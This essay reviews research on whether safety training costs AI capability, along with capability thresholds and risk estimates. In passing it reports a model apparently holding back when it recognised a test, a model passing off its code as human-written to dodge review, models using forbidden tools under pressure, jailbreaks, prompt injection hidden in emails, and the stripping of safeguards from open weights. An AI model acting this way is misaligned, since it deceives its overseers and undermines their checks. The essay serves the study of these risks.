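Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this sequence of training. That limit matters because the training was crude. The safety data consisted of harmful questions, with no maths or science mixed in to maintain the model's skills in those subjects. A model trained five times over on a thousand examples with very little reasoning may well learn to reason less about everything.

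### A theory of the trade-off in fine-tuning

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who already has a safe model and wants to train it further on a task, such as coding. This training can damage safety even when the task data is harmless, so the developer has to protect safety, which may interfere with learning the task.

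They measure both effects with the loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the answers it is meant to produce. The safety gap, G_s, is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest possible loss. The capability gap, G_f, is the same difference for the task, and zero is the best value for both gaps.

**Protecting safety with data.** The developer trains on the task and on some safety data at once, with a weight λ on the safety data. The original safety data may not be public, so the developer may have to use a substitute. Chen and colleagues assume that the model's log-probabilities are bounded and that it is able to reproduce the answers in each dataset. The safety gap is then at most a sum of terms that shrink as λ grows and as the substitute becomes more like the original. The limit on the capability gap is

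$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\; D_{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

Here D̂(x) is how often the input x appears in the safety data, and the last term measures how far the safety data's answers to x differ from the task's answers. The capability gap can therefore grow with λ only through inputs that appear in both datasets with conflicting answers. If the datasets share no inputs, the sum is zero however large λ is. Under these assumptions, training a model to refuse weapons requests, however firmly, would not reduce its coding ability.

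The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task's answers to task inputs and safe answers to everything else. This is too optimistic, because in practice the same weights handle both kinds of input. A real model may not be able to represent that combination, and training may not produce it.

To protect safety, the developer can train only on task data while keeping the model's weights within a distance ε of the safe model's weights. Chen and colleagues assume that, within this distance, the safety loss changes by at most L_s per unit of movement and the task loss is smooth. The safety gap can then grow by at most L_s × ε. The capability guarantee is better when the task loss is steep around the safe model, because a small change in the weights then reduces the task loss a lot.

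The paper's four main results are all upper limits on a gap. They show how large the damage can get. Proving that some damage is unavoidable would also require lower limits, so the word "fundamental" in the title is stronger than the theorems justify.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated that as its safety training. The experiments therefore show competition between two bodies of training data, but they don't test safety training specifically. The competition does follow the theory. As the weight on Orca rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model kept more of what it had learned from Orca and learned less of the new task. Code, which overlaps little with Orca, was affected least. Keeping the weights close to their original values preserved the earlier training well but left the model worse at the new task than training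 on both datasets did.

### Early evidence that alignment could be free

Researchers worried about an alignment tax before reasoning models existed. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), defines the tax as an additional cost for aligning a model and warns that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

The first measurements were encouraging. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave Anthropic's models a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two Python coding tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a language test, it slightly lowered scores at every model size. Prompting was a mild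 intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive ones might still reduce capability.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a stronger method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. After this training, small models did worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when they were given no worked examples and about the same when they were given some. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score before safety training minus the score after it, so the tax was negative for these two models on the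 tests without examples.

Bai and colleagues started from models trained only to predict text. Such models are bad at following instructions, so almost any training as an assistant will raise some of their scores. The training also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the gain doesn't show that the harmlessness training didn't reduce capability. Huang and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions and reason, so those models had more capability to lose.

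Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. When they made harmlessness ten times as important in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter preference model but by only 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. They also note that the largest models may have done well in RLHF because the feedback data came from conversations with models of that size.

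### Safety data in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues raised the same idea in their work on reasoning models. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point, and they suspected this was because the SafeChain examples came from a larger DeepSeek model. They guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this guess by having the model s1.1-7B rewrite the safety training examples in its own words. When a rewrite was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original example. They then trained the model on these examples as usual. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and 38.3% on three safety tests.

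| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The capability loss fell from 39 points to 9 with DirectRefusal, from 37 to 16 with R1-ACT, and only from 17 to 14 with STAR-1. Safety stayed about the same, except that the model trained on the rewritten DirectRefusal data was slightly less resistant to jailbreaks, so a small part of its recovered capability may have come from weaker safety training.

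Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning declined more when the training data was less like the model's own style, and that as few as ten examples could produce effective refusals. If ten examples are enough, the model could already identify most of what it should refuse, and a thousand may have been far more than it needed.

### Protecting reasoning during training

A more direct approach is to train for safety and reasoning together and remove conflicts between them as they arise. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning. Another model grades each response to a harmful prompt on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, the response is free of harmful content, the reasoning and answer agree, and the answer offers any useful advice. The training also includes maths, code and general problems with checkable answers.

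At each step, the method works out which way to move the weights to improve safety (g_s) and which way to improve reasoning (g_r). If the two directions conflict, it removes the part of the safety direction that would harm reasoning:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\; g_r$$

Suppose a model had only two weights, reasoning improved in the direction (1, 0) and safety improved in the direction (−1, 2). A step in the safety direction would reduce reasoning. The formula changes the safety direction to (0, 2), which still improves safety but leaves reasoning unchanged. This protection is exact only for very small steps. For larger steps, Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total loss, and this limit grows with the square of the step size.

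They applied the method to three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. In this table, capability is the average score on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge, and safety is the average of several safety scores.

| Parameters | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
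| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

The tax almost disappears on these averages, but some individual scores fell. The smallest model's gain came from a coding test and one extra AIME problem, and it did slightly worse on MATH500 and on general knowledge. The 7-billion model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, a loss that does not show in the average. When the team trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. That run also took 500 training steps on 1,024 processors, and this computing is part of the tax under OpenAI's old definition, which counts any additional cost.

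Some of the loss showed up elsewhere, as refusals of harmless questions. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model refused 4.7% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Safety training with this method raised that to 47.7%, and adding harmless questions to the training brought it down to 22.3%. That is better than the 35% for a model trained on STAR-1, but still almost five times the original rate. These questions are deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, but a developer who looked only at maths and coding scores would think the safety training had caused almost no loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable, and these figures support that.

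The measured size of the tax also varies between studies. In tests by Xie and colleagues, STAR-1 lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 17 points. Sun and colleagues tested a different model of the same size on other benchmarks and found a drop of 4 points.

### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

A model that can only comply or refuse will often get borderline requests wrong. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example about igniting a material used in fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, answered in full when the question was worded neutrally and refused when the wording sounded suspicious, though both versions asked for the same information.

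For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the training rewarded. One model scores how well a response keeps to the safety policy (s), another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$\text{reward} = h \times s$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. Suppose a dangerous full answer scores h = 1 and s = 0, a flat refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation without the risky details scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. If the reward is h × s, these responses get 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. Under r − λc, a helpful enough answer can outweigh any harm if λ is low, but under h × s a clear violation gets no reward however helpful it is. Mild violations can still get a higher reward than the general explanation, because a full answer with s = 0.8 would get 0.8.

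To test the method, the team used it to train one version of a model resembling o4-mini, and trained an otherwise identical version to refuse. Human reviewers compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them innocent. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, against 87% for the refusing version. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusing version more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. The reviewers also rated GPT-5 safer and more helpful than o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

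The new version dominates the refusing one on the capability–risk plane, since it is both safer and more useful on these measures. Refusal training had therefore achieved less safety and usefulness than was possible. The gap in safety is small, however, and in the automated tests the new version gave unsafe answers slightly more often to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious. In a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two versions were equally safe, and the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

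Some of the gain in the automated tests comes from the scoring scale. A flat refusal automatically gets 1, the lowest score, and a refusal with some safety advice gets 2, so a model that adds advice outscores one that only refuses, even if neither gives the user what they asked for. The comparison also covers only two kinds of safety training, with no model that had none, and it uses sensitive prompts instead of maths or coding, so it doesn't measure the tax that Huang and colleagues found. It does show that a developer can avoid much of the loss of usefulness caused by refusals.

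Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, reached a similar result by an unusual method. They trained add-on modules on harmful answers, one for each subject, and then used 800 safe and informative answers to train a router that combines the modules. The share of safe responses from Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 17% to 91%, and the informativeness of the safe responses rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10. But the modules still contain the harmful knowledge, so if the developer published the weights, anyone could remove the router and use the modules directly.

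### The cost that better training can't remove

None of these methods prevents the loss that occurs when the useful part of an answer is also the dangerous part. When asked the neutral version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers and offered a checklist for equipment suppliers and a circuit template to fill in. For most people this is a good answer. A licensed technician planning a display would have liked the numbers, but the same numbers would help someone build a bomb. Better training can make the refusal more polite, but it can't give the technician the numbers without giving them to everybody else. The same problem affects a virologist when a classifier flags their question and sends it to a weaker model.

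This is the strongest remaining version of the view that safety reduces capability, and it applies much more narrowly than the experiments on maths scores seem to suggest. A developer can reduce this loss by finding out who is asking and giving vetted professionals a less restricted model. Vetting has drawbacks, such as delays and the loss of privacy, and some dishonest people will get through. A developer who can't or won't check users must choose between a model that is less useful to technicians and one that also helps bomb-makers.

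## The view that risk follows capability

A fireworks technician and a bomb-maker may ask a language model for the same numbers, and their requests are a problem only if the model knows the answer. People who hold that risk follows capability start from this point, but they often combine two claims that can be accepted separately. The first is that a model can't help anyone do more harm than its abilities allow, so testers should measure those abilities with its safety constraints off. The second is that scores on many safety tests rise or fall with general capability, so those scores are a poor measure of safety.

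### The most harm a model could help with

Suppose that the model in the virus example always complies and no filter ever stops it. In the risk formula, the factors for complying and for passing the filter become 1, and what remains is a ceiling:

$$\text{risk} \le P(\text{ask}) \times P(\text{make the difference}) \times \text{severity}$$

If a model is too weak to affect whether an attempt to cause harm succeeds, the most risk it can add is near zero, even if it complies with every request. This is the reasoning behind helpful-only testing.

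What a model can do without its safeguards matters even to a developer whose customers use only the constrained version, because constraints can fail. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't think states were making this a priority. If a model is downloadable, nobody has to steal the weights, and *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) showed that people can remove such a model's safeguards while its dangerous capability remains. That capability also tends to increase with model size. Across the Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, larger models correctly answered more multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

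Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the effect of release as a single multiplier. If E[H] is the yearly harm to expect from a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, then the harm under some other kind of release, r, is

$$E[H_r] = s_r \times E[H]$$

Restricting a model to vetted users makes s less than 1. Publishing the weights can make it greater than 1, because people can copy the model, train it further and build it into their own tools. The value of s is hard to know. Anterola and colleagues chose their values for illustration and admit that their evidence is weakest here.

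### Capability thresholds

A developer that sets a capability threshold names a dangerous ability and commits to extra precautions once a model has it. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

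Anthropic placed both Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026, and Mythos 5 between the two thresholds. It found CB-1 hard to judge with full confidence, but Mythos 5 gave specific advice that could save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic therefore treated the threshold as crossed and applied the corresponding protections, including classifiers, a bug bounty programme and security against theft of the weights.

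The CB-2 decision was harder, and Anthropic called it "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from the crop-disease exercise, where having a specialist gave teams no clear advantage. But the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes, and when five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model doesn't replace most kinds of world-class expert, though it may now do so in a few areas. It also concluded that the model could probably speed up a well-funded team's work on new weapons and make the team more likely to succeed. A model can therefore add a good deal of risk and still be below the threshold.

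The wording of a threshold can decide whether a model meets it. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic, assessing Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, said that on a literal reading "many models already" gave significant help to people developing new weapons. Anthropic thought this reading missed the danger the threshold was meant to capture and expected to revise the text. Two months later, it applied the definition about replacing scarce specialists to Mythos 5. The revision may well be an improvement, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the developer can redefine it as its models approach it.

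Thresholds also differ between companies. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic had dropped its cyberattack category by February 2026, while Google DeepMind had one threshold for cyberattacks and OpenAI had two, High and Critical. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI has decided that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both meet that level, according to its system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). It released both models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't have to stop a release, but the argument for safety then depends on the safeguards.

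### When more capability adds little risk

In biology, test scores have risen faster than measured help with whole projects. Virologists correctly answer about 22% of the questions in one virology set. GPT-4o scored about 30% on it in 2024, and GPT-5.5 scored about 52% in April 2026. Anthropic runs trials in which experts plan an entire project with or without a model. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but reviewers judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues warn that these trials were small and that the dip may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and held back.

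Another possible reason is that a weapons project is a chain of stages, and all of them have to succeed. If p₁ to p_k are the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the earlier ones, then

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Suppose a group has a 50% chance of planning the project properly, a 2% chance of getting the materials and a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. Its overall chance is 1 in 1,000. A model that makes the planning perfect doubles this to 1 in 500, which is the most that better planning can achieve. Almost all such groups would still fail to get the materials or fail in the laboratory.

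This is less reassuring than it looks, because there may be more than one way to get the materials. With two independent ways, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance of getting them is nearly 4%, and the overall figure almost doubles again. Anterola and colleagues also cite AI systems that design gene-editing experiments or coach people through laboratory work, and they expect the physical barriers to weaken. Nobody can check such estimates against real attacks, because there have been almost none of this kind. Risk does follow capability here, specifically capability at the hardest stages, which existing tests mostly don't measure.

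### Low capability as the argument for low risk

Unlike misuse, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, doesn't require a person with bad intentions, but a lack of capability can limit that danger too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It then argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

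METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and only secondarily because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

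The review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. If, as they argue, limited ability keeps the risk low, that reassurance will not last as the models improve, even if nothing else about them gets worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase in a year. They also find capabilities harder to measure than before, so a developer may not notice when limited ability no longer keeps the risk low.

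### A threshold for the speed of progress

Automated AI research poses a different kind of danger. A model that speeds up the development of its successors may harm nobody directly, but it leaves less time to prepare for what those successors can do. Anterola and colleagues saw no reliable way to estimate the resulting harm, so in July 2026 they proposed measuring the speed of development instead.

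Anterola and colleagues started from the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's, as of April, was a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation. OpenAI's was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's was progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. Progress at twice the usual rate for a year gives 24 months' worth in 12, and progress at five times the usual rate for three months gives 15 months' worth in 3, so both add 12 months of progress. Making that gain in three months takes a more powerful model, so OpenAI's threshold is harder to reach than Anthropic's. Anterola and colleagues chose OpenAI's as the minimum that all three companies should be able to accept.

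To measure progress they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the rate of improvement between a company's newest leading model, n, and the one k releases earlier is

$$r = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}$$

The company has crossed the threshold if r is at least five times a fixed baseline rate, r₀, and the two models were released at least three months apart. The baseline has to be fixed because if it rose with each new acceleration, the company might never cross the threshold.

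For Claude Mythos Preview, they took the scores from Anthropic's system card.

| Comparison | Points gained | Days | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) | 16 | 357 | 16.36 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (145) to Mythos Preview (161) | 16 | 134 | 43.58 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (152) to Mythos Preview (161) | 9 | 61 | 53.85 | 3.29 |

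The relevant comparison is with Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview reached 2.66 times the baseline, below the threshold of five times. To reach the threshold, it would have had to gain about 30 more points in the 134 days after Opus 4.5's release and score about 175. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a PDF, but an error of a point or two wouldn't change the result.

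The rule has acknowledged weaknesses. It is backward-looking, since Mythos Preview's gains came before the model was available to help with research. It doesn't distinguish an acceleration caused by AI from one caused by buying more computers. And it relies on release dates, which a company can push back.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the last two points matter. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The figure includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz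 notes that an earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

An acceleration of 1.9 is far below the proposed threshold of five but very close to Anthropic's own threshold of two. In June Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised the company's own analysis,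 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is fair, but a public threshold is less useful when only the company and its invited reviewers can see whether a model has crossed it.

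### Safety tests that follow capability

The best-known test of the claim about benchmarks is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything that an ordinary capability test would miss. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that tests with more varied scores didn't count for more. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and each model's value on it was its capability score. Scores ran from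 −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. This is the Spearman correlation. If no models tie, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation for m models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

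Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety. The squared differences between the ranks add to 4, so ρ is 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low.

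| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
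| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge of biology | −87.5% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capability. A developer could have trained a bigger model, scored higher on TruthfulQA or MT-Bench, and announced that the model was safer.

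A measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can unintentionally track capability. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, for which lower is better, are 0.09 and 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards being right. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had 20.1%. The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare two calibration methods on the same model.

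With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to about 70%, so the line between high and low correlations is blurry. The models also ranged from tiny to large, and a test that separates those may not separate two leading models. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that gave random scores would also have one. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be worth improving, because people are better off if models repeat fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to work on problems that scaling up models won't solve by itself.

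Later findings mostly fit the pattern. The Llama 3 results show hazardous knowledge growing with scale, as the strongly negative WMDP correlation would suggest. The weak link between propensity and capability in *PropensityBench* also fits. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, was slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview. But it had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack a model. According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic recommended in November 2026 that safety tests measure whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely, and not just what the model can do.

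### Below the ceiling

The main objection to judging risk by capability is that capability sets only an upper limit on the risk of misuse, and a model's actual risk may be lower. Imagine two models that, without safeguards, would be equally useful to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. One complies with 20% of dangerous requests, and its filter lets through half of those answers, so 10% of the requests succeed. The other complies with 1%, and its filter lets through 1% of those answers, so one request in 10,000 succeeds. The first model is a thousand times as risky in use, but testing only the helpful-only versions would not reveal the difference.

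Defenders of capability testing can accept all this, because they are planning for cases where the constraints fail and the two models are equally dangerous. How much the capability ceiling should count therefore depends on how likely the constraints are to fail. It should count for a great deal when anyone can download the model's weights, and for less when the model stays on its developer's servers behind filters that have survived serious attacks.

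A ceiling set from test results may also be too low, because a capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Safety margins help, and so does treating a threshold as crossed when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic did with CB-1.

The ceiling doesn't cover harm that a model causes on its own initiative, because the formula starts with somebody asking for something dangerous. Some of that harm takes very little skill. Anthropic found a case in which Mythos 5 tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, which no test of virology or hacking would have predicted.

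## The view that models of equal capability can differ widely in risk

People who hold this view say that a model's capability sets an upper limit on its risk, but that models fall below this limit by very different amounts. They argue that a tester who knows only a model's capabilities therefore knows little about how dangerous it is. Their evidence comes from giving many models the same opportunities to misbehave, and from comparing models with their successors.

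### A gap of 180 times

Imagine two models, Fir and Hazel, that both complete a hazardous task 80% of the time when they try. Fir tries in response to 90% of requests, and nothing filters its answers. Hazel tries in response to only 10%, and a filter stops 95% of those attempts. The chance that a single request succeeds is

$$\text{Fir: } 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72 \qquad\qquad \text{Hazel: } 0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.004$$

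A request to Fir is 180 times as likely to succeed as one to Hazel. Hazel's refusals account for a factor of 9 and its filter for a factor of 20.

The gap shrinks when someone can ask again. If every try is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries with Hazel is

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{100} \approx 0.33$$

Fir will almost certainly succeed by the fourth try, so for a person with 100 tries, it is about three times as dangerous as Hazel.

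Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in either direction. Suppose Hazel's filter always recognises 95% of hazardous tasks and never recognises the other 5%. Averaged over all tasks, a request still has a 0.004 chance of success. But people whose task the filter recognises never get help, while people whose task it misses have an 8% chance on each try and are almost certain to succeed within 100 tries. Overall, 5% of people succeed, instead of the 33% expected under independence. Whenever some tasks are consistently harder than others, repeated tries at one task are less likely to succeed than the formula predicts.

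Real attackers also learn from their failures, which makes success more likely than the formula predicts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), publicly available attacks never worked on the agent running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for stronger attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 held out for more rounds than the other open-weight models, but for fewer than the closed American ones. The failure of the public attacks was therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do.

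If someone finds a wording that always gets past Hazel's refusals and filter, every later try has an 80% chance of success, the same as with Fir. Depending on how the filter fails and how fast attackers learn, the chance of success within 100 tries could be anywhere from 5% to nearly 100%.

### Twelve models under pressure

In *PropensityBench*, researchers gave 12 models 5,874 simulated tasks, each of which could be completed with either a safe tool or a forbidden one. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the damage it would do. But the researchers rigged the safe tool to always return an error and told the model that the fault lay in the system behind it. They then increased the pressure with up to 12 messages from increasingly senior people, for instance about a shrinking deadline, the company's losses or the small chance that anyone would notice.

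A model fails a task if it uses the forbidden tool at any point. Its score is the percentage of tasks it fails, averaged over cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes copying itself and acquiring resources. The forbidden tool needs no input and always works, so a weak model can use it as easily as a strong one.

The scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of 46.9%. The researchers ran each model three times, and its score varied by only about one percentage point between runs.

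The correlation between the models' scores and their LMArena ratings, which are based on people's votes, was about 0.10. The paper's text describes this as a correlation between capability and safety, but the chart's caption implies one between capability and propensity, so the direction is unclear. The direction hardly matters at that size, since capability would account for about 1% of the variation in the scores. But with only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that capability and propensity are unrelated, and the large differences between individual models are more convincing.

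### Three pairs with similar capability

A more direct test is to compare the risk of models with similar capability scores. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 through three safety benchmarks for agents. One of these, AgentHarm, has 44 harmful multi-step tasks and scores a model on how much of each task it completes. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab gave 18 models the same capability tests. For biology and chemistry, the lab also tested how much hazardous knowledge each model had and how readily it refused to share it.

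CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models in September 2025. The pairs in this table come from these sources and *PropensityBench*.

| Pair, safer model first | Capability | Risk | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% and 50.0% on GPQA | Completed 22% and 61% of the harmful work in AgentHarm | 2.8 |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8% and 73.2% on GPQA Diamond | Used the forbidden tool in 15.8% and 68.0% of tasks | 4.3 |
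| GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek's best model | Similar across 13 benchmarks | US models answered 8% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model 94% | 12 |

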